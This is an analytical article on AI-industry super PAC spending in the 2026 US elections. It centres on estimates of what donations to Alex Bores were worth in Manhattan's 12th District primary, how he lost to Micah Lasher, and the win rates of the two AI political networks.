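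He then simulated the candidates' vote shares, starting from a guess of 35 per cent for Micah Lasher, the favourite, 25 for Bores and 15 for Bottcher. Bores lost by less than one point in 1.45 per cent of the simulations. Recent primaries in the district had drawn about 90,000 voters, so 1,000 votes would be slightly more than one point, and the chance of Bores losing by fewer than 1,000 votes was 1.6 per cent.

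Next he needed the price of a vote. His rule of thumb for an ordinary primary was that $100 of extra advertising wins one more vote. He tripled this to $300, because New York advertising is expensive and he expected the race to attract a lot of money already. At that price 1,000 votes cost $300,000, and they have a 1.6 per cent chance of deciding the result:

$300 × 1,000 ÷ 1.6 = about $190,000 for each percentage point of win probability

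He then adjusted this for timing. Political operatives had told him that early money is worth two to four times as much as late money because it attracts endorsements and discourages rivals. He used the low end of the range, since operatives have an incentive to make donors hurry. He counted 2025 donations double, lowering the cost per point to about $95,000, and launch-day donations two and a half times, lowering it to $75,000.

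Finally, he estimated how much more Leading the Future might spend against Bores if Bores raised an extra $1 million on his first day. He thought there was an 80 per cent chance that it would attack Bores anyway, in which case it might add $300,000. There was a further 5 per cent chance that the extra money would lead it to spend about $2 million on a race it would otherwise have ignored. Treating each super PAC dollar as worth a quarter of a campaign dollar, he got a loss of 8.5 per cent and rounded it up to 10. His final estimate was $105,000 per percentage point for money given later in 2025, or $85,000 for money given on launch day.

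A launch-day donor who gave $7,000 would therefore have raised Bores's chance of winning by about 0.08 percentage points, or one chance in 1,200. The calculation applies only to small additions to a campaign's budget, and Neyman warned readers not to conclude that $8.5 million would guarantee victory.

He also saw an advantage in the rule that a candidate who loses the primary must return the second $3,500, which is meant for the general election. He thought Bores was 80 per cent likely to lose the primary, but the money would count towards the first-day total even if it was later returned. He attributed at least half of an early gift's value to the impression it made, so he considered the second $3,500 more than twice as good as the first per dollar not returned.

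On these figures, the $186,000 that Bores received from Anthropic's staff raised his chance of winning by at most about two percentage points, since some of it arrived after 2025. That is a useful contribution from a small group, but it was unlikely to decide a race in which Neyman gave Bores a 20 per cent chance.

### The replication and the price of a vote

Michael Dickens, who also writes on the EA Forum, rebuilt the model soon afterwards. He accepted its structure and most of its inputs. His main objection was that Neyman had used single numbers instead of ranges, so Dickens replaced most of them with ranges and used a computer to combine them. He also suspected that the 10 per cent discount for provoked opposition was too small, but had no evidence for a better figure.

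Neyman had estimated a 50% chance that the cost of one percentage point on launch day was between $40,000 and $170,000. Dickens's 50% range was $36,000 to $380,000, but it was for donations made after launch day. Dickens estimated that Neyman's range for those later donations would have been about $49,000 to $210,000, still much narrower than his own.

Nearly all of the extra uncertainty came from the cost per vote. The table shows why by recalculating Neyman's $105,000, changing one input in each row and keeping his values for the others.

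| Input changed | Range tried | Cost of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per vote | $100 to $1,000 | $35,000 to $347,000 |
| Value of early money | 3 times to 1.33 times late money | $69,000 to $157,000 |
| Chance of losing by under 1,000 votes | 2.4% to 1.2% | $69,000 to $139,000 |
| Loss from provoked opposition | None to 30% | $94,000 to $134,000 |

The answer is directly proportional to the cost per vote, as it is to some of the other inputs, but the cost per vote is more uncertain. A reasonable person could believe that a vote costs $100 or $1,000, whereas nobody could seriously argue that early money is worth ten times as much as late money, or a tenth as much. Dickens had spent only 15 minutes looking for studies of the cost per vote, and thought another five or ten hours on it would improve the model more than anything else.

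In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, published in April 2026, Neyman lowered his estimate of the votes $3,500 would win from twelve to about five, or $700 per vote. He did so because Bores had raised more than he expected, outside groups were spending far more, and he had become slightly more sceptical of campaign spending in general. The race also looked closer, which made each vote about one and a half times as valuable, but the advantage of early money had gone. He estimated that $3,500 would now add a little over 0.01 percentage points to Bores's chance of winning, compared with 0.04 on launch day.

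He also stopped recommending the second $3,500, because the last quarterly deadline before the primary had passed and the money could no longer make the campaign's reported fundraising more impressive before the vote. When a reader pointed out that the new figure looked inconsistent with the old one, he added a note explaining each change.

Bores lost to Lasher that June, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* put the result at 39.1 per cent to 35, a gap of about 3,700 votes if 90,000 people voted. Under the model, Bores had only a 1.6 per cent chance of losing by 1,000 votes or fewer, so one loss by a larger margin cannot refute it.

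Tom Smith, a volunteer on the Bores campaign, found that about 2 per cent of past primaries for open House seats were decided by 100 votes or fewer. Neyman's simple model implies a chance of about 0.4 per cent for the New York race. Many primaries have far fewer than 90,000 voters, which makes a 100-vote margin more likely, but the comparison gives no reason to think Neyman exaggerated the chance of a close finish.

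### What political science says about buying votes

Neyman admitted that he had no good source for the $100 figure behind his $300 one. He had combined his own impressions with numbers that experts had mentioned casually. Researchers have studied the effect of campaign money for decades, but it is hard to measure because donors prefer popular candidates, who might have won without the money. Protect Our Future's win rate is hard to judge for the same reason.

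Adam Bonica's work on early fundraising found that the candidate who raises the most money usually wins a contested primary. Candidates who fall behind in early fundraising are more likely to drop out within 90 days, and those who do well attract support from professional political organisations. This fits Neyman's belief that early money is worth more than late money, but the money may not be what causes the success. A candidate with many friends in the party will raise money early and win endorsements anyway, and Bonica acknowledged that party support could be the cause of early fundraising rather than its result.

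Flynn's campaign shows how misleading the link between money and winning can be. Counting outside spending, he had about 90 per cent of the money in his race. A forum member who read Bonica's chart after the defeat estimated that this share implied about an 85 per cent chance of winning. Flynn lost by two to one. Almost all of his money came from one man, so it did not measure his support among local Democrats.

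Experiments avoid the problem by choosing at random who receives a message. In work published in 2004, Alan Gerber sent campaign mail to randomly chosen households and found that it changed roughly one vote for every 12 households. If the mail cost $2 per household, each changed vote would cost $24. Dickens thought this price implausibly low, and campaigns that could win votes so cheaply would presumably send more mail until it became less effective.

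Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in 2018, after combining 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising. The average effect on whom people voted for was indistinguishable from zero, as *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) notes. Even door-knocking and phone calls make no substantial difference on average in the last two months of a general election, according to the literature review in *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of fake news.

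That result probably doesn't apply in full to primaries, because primary voters cannot simply choose by party and have more to learn from an advertisement. If it did, Neyman's $300 would be far too low. Neyman also distinguished primaries from general elections when a reader questioned his numbers. He guessed that an extra vote costs about $2,500 in a closely fought general election, 25 times his figure for an ordinary primary.

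Studies find that television advertising has a small but real effect on votes. Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti compared places that saw different amounts of advertising in the presidential elections from 2004 to 2012. When voters saw 21 more Democratic than Republican advertisements, the Democratic share of the vote rose by 0.3 percentage points, according to *How social media creators shape mass politics*. Most of the gain came from encouraging supporters to vote and discouraging opponents from voting. Online advertising seems to have less effect. About 140 mostly friendly advertisements on Facebook or Instagram during the 2020 campaign produced negligible changes in political attitudes.

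Brett Gordon and Wesley Hartmann dealt with the problem of popular candidates in another way. They used the previous year's airtime prices, which affect how much advertising a campaign can afford in a city but are unrelated to how much voters there like the candidate. Differences in votes that vary with those prices are therefore likely to come from the advertising. *Going Negative Online?* (2019) reports that they did find an effect on voters' choices.

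John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw extended this research to less prominent offices, studying elections from 2000 to 2018 for posts ranging from president to state treasurer. They tracked how votes changed as advertising changed, and compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, where viewers saw different advertisements. Television advertising affected all these elections, but had a much larger effect in minor races than in presidential ones. Unlike Spenkuch and Toniatti, they concluded that it worked mainly by changing people's minds.

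An unknown candidate in a House primary resembles a candidate for state treasurer more than a candidate for president, so these findings favour Neyman. They are harder to apply to Manhattan, though, because a television advertisement there reaches millions of people who cannot vote in the district. Neyman expected the campaign to spend its extra money on cheaper forms of advertising for that reason.

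Two estimates suggest that the cost of winning a vote varies widely. Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi put it at $145, based on House elections between 1990 and 2000. In Oregon, Flynn's side spent an average of $1,217 for each vote he received. The votes that his advertising won must have cost more than that, since some people would have voted for him without it.

Smith offered a more hopeful example from the 2026 Senate primary in Iowa. Zach Wahls led the polls by about 15 points before a super PAC spent around $10 million supporting his opponent, Josh Turek, who won by about 25. Smith estimated that the spending changed the margin by 75,000 votes, at about $130 each, though he thought $200 might be more accurate because other events may have helped Turek. The estimate assumes that almost nothing else influenced voters during the campaign, which a single race cannot establish. Flynn's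 supporters spent even more without a similar effect.

A guess of $100 to $300 per vote is defensible for a candidate whom few voters know, but much less so for the last few thousand dollars in a race where both AI networks have advertised heavily. Smith himself thought that by June a $3,500 donation to Bores won only about four votes, or $875 per vote. None of these studies measured the effect of a small extra donation in a crowded and expensive primary, so Dickens's wide range is a better summary of what is known than Neyman's narrower one.

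### From a seat in Congress to the risk of extinction

Donors worried about AI want Bores in Congress because they think he would make a catastrophe less likely. Neyman also tried to estimate this effect, and concluded that electing Bores would reduce existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its future potential, by about 1 in 5,000.

He started from his belief that existential risk would be about five percentage points lower if the American government generally made wise decisions about AI than if it made unwise ones. He attributed 10 per cent of the government's influence to Congress, and supposed that Bores would make Congress 2 per cent better on the subject. Then he doubled the result, because he thought about half of Bores's impact would come through other routes, such as becoming a cabinet secretary:

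0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

If both halves of the calculation are right, a $7,000 launch-day donation reduces existential risk by about one part in six million. Assuming the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, the donation saves about 1,300 lives on average, at a little over $5 each.

The result depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If each of the first three is ten times too high, the cost rises a thousandfold to more than $5,000 per life, roughly what the best health charities spend to save one. Political scientists can test whether advertising wins votes, but they have no set of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how much one congressman's decisions matter.

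Neyman argued that a member of the House can sometimes insert a small item into the federal budget, and that a small item in a $7 trillion budget may be worth $1 billion. He thought Bores's election would bring AI safety research an additional $50 million or so a year on average. He also thought Bores could improve other people's AI bills, or sponsor a major one if the political climate changed.

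The doubling for other routes is harder to justify. Neyman gave Bores, if elected, a 4 per cent chance of eventually joining the cabinet, a 2 per cent chance of becoming a governor and a 0.2 per cent chance of becoming president. These small chances would matter as much as a certain seat in the House only if each of those offices were many times more influential. That may well be true of a commerce secretary, whose department deals directly with AI companies. Neyman also hoped that a victory would encourage other legislators to sponsor similar bills.

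A donation estimated to do good could instead do harm. One donor noted that every candidate who made AI safety a priority was a Democrat, and worried that funding them would make the issue partisan. A reader of Neyman's post found a comment in which Bores described safe AI as a way to "win the AI race", and feared that a politician who thought this way would support modest rules but resist stronger ones. The value of a donation to Bores also depends on how much better he would be than whoever would hold the seat if he lost.

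Neyman's comparison with other uses of the money partly avoids these difficulties. At $85,000 per percentage point, the whole seat is worth $8.5 million in small donations. He guessed that the same sum could train about ten additional people for careers in AI policy, and he judged Bores more valuable than all ten. This is still a matter of opinion, but people who know Congress can debate it sensibly. The comparison should also account for tax, because campaign gifts are not deductible. A donor who itemises deductions and pays a 40 per cent rate could give a charity about $11,700 for the same cost as giving Bores $7,000.

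### What donors may pay later

The public record of hard-money gifts matters more to AI safety donors than to most people, because many of these donors might want federal government jobs. The law forbids agencies from considering political donations when they hire ordinary civil servants, though a president may prefer loyal people for political appointments. Neyman believed the Trump administration was probably ignoring the rule for at least some jobs.

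He tried to estimate this risk as well. He put the chance that a present or future administration would discriminate against donors at 50 per cent. If one did, he thought a donation would keep a technical researcher from getting the job 20 per cent of the time and a policy researcher 40 per cent of the time, because agencies would look harder at the politics of people who make policy. For those who apply, that makes the overall risk 10 per cent for technical researchers and 20 per cent for policy researchers.

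The expected loss also depends on *p*, the chance that the donor will want a government job, and *r*, the good she would do there as a fraction of the good Bores would do in Congress. For a technical researcher, the loss is 10 per cent of *p* × *r*. Neyman estimated that giving the maximum to Bores, and to the few later candidates of his quality, would do as much good as a 0.2-percentage-point increase in Bores's chance of winning. Giving is therefore worthwhile for a technical researcher if *p* × *r* is below 2 per cent, and for a policy researcher if it is below 1 per cent.

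He thought a typical technical researcher had at most a 10 per cent chance of seeking such a job and would do 3 per cent as much good as Bores, which makes at most 0.3 per cent, well below the limit. For a policy researcher in Washington who had an even chance of applying and would do 2 per cent as much good, the figure is 1 per cent, exactly at her limit. Neyman advised a junior researcher at a nonpartisan think tank, with no history of donations, not to give. He also advised most AI safety researchers against small gifts of around $250, because these do little good but put the donor's name on the record.

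His conclusion for technical researchers looks much less secure at the April price of a vote. At that price, a $3,500 gift raised Bores's chance by only about 0.012 percentage points. If later opportunities were no better, the limit for *p* × *r* would fall from 2 per cent to less than 0.4 per cent, slightly above his figure for a typical technical researcher.

Some readers thought Neyman was exaggerating the danger. One pointed out that JD Vance had compared Trump to Hitler and still become his vice-president. Another replied that people in the government had confirmed that officials were checking whether applicants had supported Democrats. Vance's career is a poor guide for a junior analyst, who has no political following to offer in exchange for forgiveness. But the evidence for the danger is anecdotal, and Neyman's 20 and 40 per cent are guesses.

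People who already have large or recent donations to Democrats on record lose little by making another, so the advice matters most for those who have stayed out of party politics. They can usually stay anonymous by giving to a 501(c)(4) group, but the candidate then cannot decide how the money is spent and does not learn who gave it.

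## New York's 12th District: the race both networks fought

Neyman expected Leading the Future to attack Alex Bores but did not foresee how much money the race would attract. By the time Manhattan's Democrats voted on 23 June 2026, super PACs concerned with AI had spent about $27 million for or against Bores. He came second, 4,303 votes behind Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the state Assembly.

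The 12th District covers Manhattan from about 17th Street to 100th Street, including the Upper West Side, Midtown and the Upper East Side. Jerry Nadler, its congressman, won more than 80 per cent of the vote in 2024. When he announced his retirement in September 2025, the Democratic primary became the election that would effectively decide the seat. Bores had represented part of the Upper East Side in the Assembly since 2023. He has a graduate degree in computer science and was once an engineer at Palantir.

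### Why Leading the Future chose him

In an essay for The Nation, Bores (2026) recalled a call on 16 November 2025 telling him that an AI super PAC had made him its main enemy and would spend "millions" against him. The next day, Leading the Future's heads issued a statement attacking the RAISE Act as "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" America's lead in AI, according to a CNBC report republished by Newsio (*AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat*, 2025). Bores replied that if they feared regulators who understood their business, they were "telling on themselves", Common Dreams reported.

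The plan came from Fairshake, which had spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the crypto industry. His defeat was a warning to other politicians not to oppose the industry. Bores was a good choice for a second warning because he had written one of the country's best-known AI laws. He was also likely to lose anyway, so Leading the Future could expect to take credit for his defeat. He was the only candidate it had opposed by the primary, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*.

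Public First wanted to send the opposite message. Its co-founder Brad Carson said it aimed to assure politicians that "the Death Star" would not destroy them for engaging with AI policy, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. Both networks therefore had reasons to spend more in Manhattan than one House seat was worth to them.

### How the spending grew

Leading the Future raised its pledge to at least $10 million three weeks after its first announcement. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, released its first advertisement before the end of 2025 and, according to Neyman's figures, had spent about $2.5 million by April. It had spent roughly $8 million by the vote, more than two-thirds of it in about the last two months.

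Most of the money for Bores arrived late in the race, and Transformer attributes much of it to a backlash against the attacks. Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC spent more than $13 million. You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million. DREAM NYC, whose donors included AI workers and people with links to effective altruism, spent $2.5 million. Employees of AI companies also gave Bores's campaign more than $450,000 in hard money.

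Reports of the spending give different totals, mostly because they count different groups. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found $21.3 million in federal filings, counting only the two networks. If Leading the Future spent $8 million of that, Public First spent about $13.3 million, which agrees with Transformer's figure. Adding the $5.8 million from Larsen's committee and DREAM NYC gives $27.1 million, the total most newspapers used.

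A Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV Profit after the midterms gives the same $8 million against Bores but puts Public First's spending for him at $15 million, about $1.7 million more than the filings imply. Bloomberg got Public First's national total from the group itself, and the Bores figure probably came from the group too. A group's own total can include costs, such as polling, that it does not have to report as spending for a candidate.

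Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have paid for any of the advertisements in the race, although *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) treats it as a fight between the two companies, as do many other journalists. OpenAI's president and his wife gave to Leading the Future personally, and Anthropic had barred Public First from using the company's donations on elections.

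The $27 million also excludes spending by Lasher's largest backer, former mayor Michael Bloomberg. By April Bloomberg had said he would spend $5 million supporting Lasher, and he eventually spent at least $10 million. Together with Leading the Future's attacks, this brought outside spending against Bores to about $18 million, compared with about $19 million for him. Bores's side had more than twice as much AI money as its opponents, but almost no advantage in total outside spending.

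### What voters heard about AI

Think Big's first advertisement attacked Bores for supporting AI regulation. Earlier that winter, however, he had predicted that the group's strategy would have little to do with policy, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). Later advertisements largely fit that prediction, criticising him for having worked at Palantir, taking donations from its employees and receiving support from rival super PACs.

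Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, had himself donated to the network's Republican arm. Bores's campaign mocked the contradiction, saying that the super PAC was accusing a legislator who had written a strict AI law of secretly working for the AI industry, and that it was mailing glossy leaflets full of online AI jargon to Upper East Side Democrats.

The change of subject made sense because opposing AI rules is unpopular. NOTUS cites a Gallup poll in which 80 per cent of Americans supported AI safety even if it slowed development. In a Democratic primary, a candidate's past job at a company whose co-founder is a major Trump donor was a much better target for attack.

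The attacks had the opposite effect on Bores's own campaign, and after November he made AI arguably his main issue. Neyman had expected him to say little about it because few voters cared. Bores proposed mandatory reporting and independent safety tests for the most advanced models, along with emergency plans that might include a kill switch. In April he also proposed taxing AI use and shares in AI companies and paying the proceeds to the public to compensate for lost jobs.

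Bores also argued that a vote for his opponents was a vote for unregulated AI. That was unfair to Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a national moratorium on building data centres. When Naaman Zhou of The New Yorker asked Bores where he and Lasher disagreed on policy, Bores could not name anything.

### The result

Democrats cast 107,890 votes. The table gives the result and the sums the candidates had raised for their own campaigns by 3 June.

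| Candidate | Votes | Share | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 41,940 | 38.9% | $2.6m |
| Alex Bores | 37,637 | 34.9% | $3.7m |
| Jack Schlossberg | 11,719 | 10.9% | $3.9m |
| Nina Schwalbe | 7,819 | 7.2% | $0.6m |
| George Conway | 6,588 | 6.1% | $6.6m |
| Others | 2,187 | 2.0% | $0.3m |

Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, had a large following on social media. Conway, a lawyer and former Republican, ran on a promise to impeach Trump. He raised the most hard money, about $1,000 per vote he received, but finished fifth. Schwalbe, a health campaigner, became well known only towards the end of the race and finished ahead of Conway with less than a tenth as much money.

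### Whether the attacks helped or hurt Bores

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that favours AI regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He credited the backlash with taking Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, had predicted on the day of the announcement that the attacks would strengthen Bores's reputation as a champion of AI safety.

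Bores received unusual attention for a House candidate. The New York Times and Wired covered the billionaires' campaign against him, and he appeared on Ezra Klein's podcast. In the last week, *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) and *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) presented the race to left-leaning readers as a fight with the AI industry. Neyman thought in April that the attacks had improved Bores's chances by drawing coverage like this.

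The polls support Calvin's claim less well than he suggested. Schoen Cooperman Research still had Bores at 9 per cent in early February, almost three months after Leading the Future named him. Bores's support rose during the spring, but so did that of Lasher, whom Leading the Future did not attack. The clearest comparisons come from firms that polled the race twice.

| Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg |
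|---|---|---|---|
| GQR, 25 February–2 March | 11% | 11% | 25% |
| GQR, 12–14 May | 26% | 23% | 14% |
| Hart Research, 9–13 March | 19% | 14% | 22% |
| Hart Research, 6–9 May | 21% | 20% | 17% |

Bores gained slightly more than Lasher in GQR's polls and slightly less in Hart's. Each poll had only 400 or 500 respondents, so these differences mean little. Both men gained as Schlossberg declined and undecided voters made up their minds, and some of those gains would probably have happened without any AI money.

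Betting odds are better evidence for Calvin's view. When Leading the Future entered the race, Bores had a 10 per cent chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi, and Lasher had 61 per cent. The day before the vote, Bores had 31 per cent and Lasher 68. Counting only these two candidates, Bores's chance rose from about one in seven to almost one in three. But by then his allies had also spent $19 million, so the improvement cannot be credited to the press coverage alone.

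The opposite view is that Bores lost the seat because of the attacks. He lost by 4,303 votes, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million, so the advertisements decided the race if they lost him a vote for every $1,860 or so, which is possible. In April, Neyman estimated that $700 of campaign money would win Bores one more vote and that a super PAC's dollar was worth a quarter of a campaign's, which implies $2,800 of super PAC spending per vote. At that rate, the attacks would have lost Bores about 2,900 votes, too few to change the result. At Neyman's October estimate, equivalent to $1,200 per vote, they would have lost him about 6,700, enough to change it.

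However, the money on Bores's side would have won him about 6,800 votes at the higher price per vote and 15,800 at the lower one. Unless a dollar of attack advertising was more than twice as effective as a dollar of support, the AI money as a whole helped him.

Much of that support would probably not have come if Leading the Future had not targeted Bores. Its advertisements may well have lost him votes, but targeting him probably won him more than it lost him. Supporters of stricter AI rules can therefore be right that the attack backfired, even if Leading the Future is right that its advertisements worked.

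Leading the Future made no such claim on the night. Its co-leader, Josh Vlasto, issued a statement about national rules for AI that did not celebrate the defeat. Calvin took this as a sign that the group knew it was not responsible. Alternatively, the group may have found it awkward to boast because Lasher had just told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". In November the group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, was less restrained. He advised any "failed candidate" serious about regulation, apparently meaning Bores, to build a broad coalition.

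Public First did not get what it wanted either. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had hoped to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

### Whether his allies' money hurt him

Bores campaigned against billionaires while one billionaire, Larsen, put $3.3 million toward his advertising. Lasher and Schlossberg both used this against him, claiming he would be a puppet of the crypto industry in Congress. In his concession speech Bores called Leading the Future's donors "a handful of oligarchs", but Larsen's support for him weakened the charge.

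A reader of Transformer's article commented that Bores would have had more credibility on AI "if he wasn't taking millions from Anthropic". Anthropic had not given him millions, but the distinction between the company's money, its employees' money and Public First's money is hard to explain in a campaign. It is unclear from one comment how many voters agreed.

Bores lost little ground to Lasher after the middle of May, as the late advertising reached voters, which suggests that the money did not seriously damage him. An Emerson College poll on 16 and 17 May had Bores at 20 per cent and Lasher at 22, with 32 per cent undecided. By election day Bores had gained 15 points and Lasher 17, so voters who decided late seem to have divided almost evenly between them.

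This makes a large backlash unlikely. A small one is still possible, since the advertisements could have attracted about as many voters as they annoyed. It is also hard to show that the advertisements helped. At best, Jobs and Democracy's $13 million narrowed the defeat.

Carrick Flynn's campaign in Oregon is an imperfect parallel. Unlike Flynn, Bores had passed laws and won elections, and he received nearly twice Flynn's share of the vote. Lasher's reliance on Michael Bloomberg suggests that primary voters do not always punish a candidate for having a billionaire backer, although Bloomberg had been their mayor for 12 years.

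### Local politics and the other candidates

New York's local press mostly attributed the result to geography and endorsements. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) described Lasher as Nadler's chosen successor, who had kept the seat for the West Side. Lasher had worked for Nadler and had been Governor Kathy Hochul's policy director, and both endorsed him. Nadler endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026), so the endorsement may explain some of Lasher's rise in the spring polls. Erik Bottcher, the councilman whose first-day fundraising Neyman had wanted Bores to beat, dropped out and also supported Lasher.

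The state AFL-CIO, the city's teachers' union and its largest union of public employees all endorsed Bores. So did Carolyn Maloney, who had represented the East Side until she lost to Nadler in 2022, after a new map put them in the same district. She attended Bores's election-night party, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, whose candidates did well elsewhere in the city that night, stayed out of the race.

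Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably, as expected. He also won many Upper East Side precincts that observers had expected to go to Bores, who represented the area. Bores did best in younger neighbourhoods such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards. Older voters generally watch more television, so Leading the Future's advertising might have contributed to Bores's weakness on the Upper East Side. But older voters were also more likely to know and trust Nadler and Michael Bloomberg, and the results by neighbourhood fit either explanation.

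Schlossberg, Schwalbe and Conway took about 26,100 votes, six times Lasher's margin. New York City voters can rank candidates in primaries for city offices but not for Congress, so nobody knows whom the three candidates' supporters would have chosen otherwise. Bores would have needed about 58 per cent of them to overtake Lasher. Since Lasher was better connected and the two agreed on most subjects, there is no obvious reason to think Bores would have got that many.

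AI was probably not the deciding issue for most voters. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. The survey was national, and voters may have ranked AI differently in a Manhattan primary dominated by coverage of AI money. Voters who did care about AI could also choose Lasher with few misgivings.

Local politics best explains why Lasher won, because it favoured him before the AI advertising began. In October Neyman guessed that Lasher would get 35 per cent and Bores 25, and in November Lasher was a clear favourite on Kalshi. The AI money isn't needed to explain his win, but it may explain why he won by only four points. The attacks, the publicity and the money from Bores's allies overlapped, and the polls were too few and too small to measure the effect of each.

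### Neyman's forecast and the result

In October Neyman gave Bores a 20 per cent chance of winning, and in April 30 per cent. The defeat is only weak evidence that he was wrong. Suppose another forecaster had said 5 per cent, and an observer thought the October forecast and this one equally likely to be right. A loss had a probability of 80 per cent under Neyman's forecast and 95 per cent under the other, so after the defeat the observer should think Neyman's 46 per cent likely to be right and the other 54 per cent. It would take many such races to establish which forecaster was more accurate.

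The margin is more informative, and it favours Neyman. He had expected Bores to finish about ten points behind, and Bores finished four behind. A forecaster who had dismissed Bores as a fringe candidate would have been further off. Neyman's April estimate was also almost identical to the market's on the eve of the vote.

His assumptions about money were less accurate. He had tripled his usual figure for the price of a vote because he expected an expensive race, but it cost far more than he had allowed for. The candidates had raised nearly $18 million between them by early June. Money from the AI super PACs and Michael Bloomberg brought the total to about $55 million, or roughly $500 per vote cast.

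Neyman's October calculation accounted for the hostile spending that a strong first day of fundraising might provoke. It did not account for $19 million of spending in support of Bores, five times what his campaign had raised by 3 June. An extra $3,500 helps a candidate much less when voters already see his name often. Neyman took this into account in April, when he reduced his estimate to five votes per gift. But much of the spending in support of Bores was still to come, so even that estimate may have been too high for donations made in the final weeks.

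At Neyman's April price, Bores would have needed about $3 million more in campaign money to win, or about 860 more donors each giving the $3,500 he could spend on the primary. At the October price, he would have needed only about 370 more donors. Scott Alexander had hoped to recruit a thousand effective altruists as donors, so neither number was absurd. But both are right only if the price would have stayed the same while Bores raised about 80 per cent more than he did (at the April price) or 35 per cent more (at the October price), which is doubtful in such a crowded race.

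Volunteers might have won those votes for less money. In April Neyman guessed that a volunteer could win about one vote an hour by talking to people she already knew in the district, compared with one every five to ten hours by canvassing strangers. One supporter who messaged his Manhattan contacts estimated that he gained about 17 votes in 90 minutes. At one vote an hour, closing the gap would have taken about 4,300 hours, or nine hours each from fewer than 500 people. These guesses rest on even less evidence than the estimates for advertising, and volunteers soon run out of people they know in the district.

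Leading the Future spent $8 million to keep Bores, the author of the RAISE Act, out of Congress, but the candidate who won the seat in November had co-sponsored the act. The result also affects Neyman's estimate of what the seat was worth, because Bores's donors lost less than they would have if an opponent of regulation had won.

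## The other 2026 races and what win rates show

In 2026 Leading the Future's candidates won more often than Public First's. By Bloomberg's count in the week of the election, carried by NDTV Profit, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates had won (85 per cent), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59 per cent). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, so it will finish with 41 to 43 wins (85 to 90 per cent). Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and Bloomberg put Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more.

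Public First's 17 candidates presumably include Alex Bores, on whom it spent nearly a quarter of its money. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, but a tally of the candidates it supported would not include his defeat.

Both networks claimed success. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Win rates can't show whether either claim is right, because a network can raise its win rate by choosing candidates who don't need its help.

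### How the networks chose their candidates

Leading the Future mostly looked for safe seats where the nomination was still in doubt. In the spring it pledged $1.5 million to three House candidates: Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* described all three districts as reliably Republican, and Trump had already endorsed Flint and McGowan.

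In May it announced another $2 million for Senate primaries to support Julia Letlow in Louisiana, Kurt Alme in Montana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma. Trump had endorsed all three, and Letlow and Hern were the front-runners, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). The network also supported Democrats, including Jimmy Panetta in California and Ben McAdams in Utah. By late September it had spent in 36 House and Senate races, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which cited federal filings. Many of its candidates had little record on AI.

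Public First supported about a third as many candidates and spent roughly three times as much on each. Several of these candidates had already worked on AI policy. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel had written state AI laws in California and Colorado, and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Public First also backed Republicans in Texas, Alabama and Florida because it wants allies in both parties.

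It did not always support the candidate who wanted the strictest rules. In the Illinois primaries, both networks opposed progressives who called for relatively heavy regulation of technology and higher taxes on the rich, according to AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026).

Both sides spent mainly on primaries. The table shows the election spending the groups had reported by 20 October, as calculated by CNBC and summarised in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

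| | Primaries | General elections |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's network | about $26m | about $8m |
| Groups favouring stronger safeguards | $32.1m | $6.9m |

These sums are well below the totals that Public First and Bloomberg reported after the election. Part of the gap on Public First's side may be money it sent through other committees, such as the $2 million for Rutinel's race and the $3 million for Wiener's.

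Leading the Future told reporters that it concentrated on primaries because advertising there does more to make a candidate known and shape their position on AI, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate influence, explained it differently to Sledge. He thought the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout" and had learned to keep out of sight.

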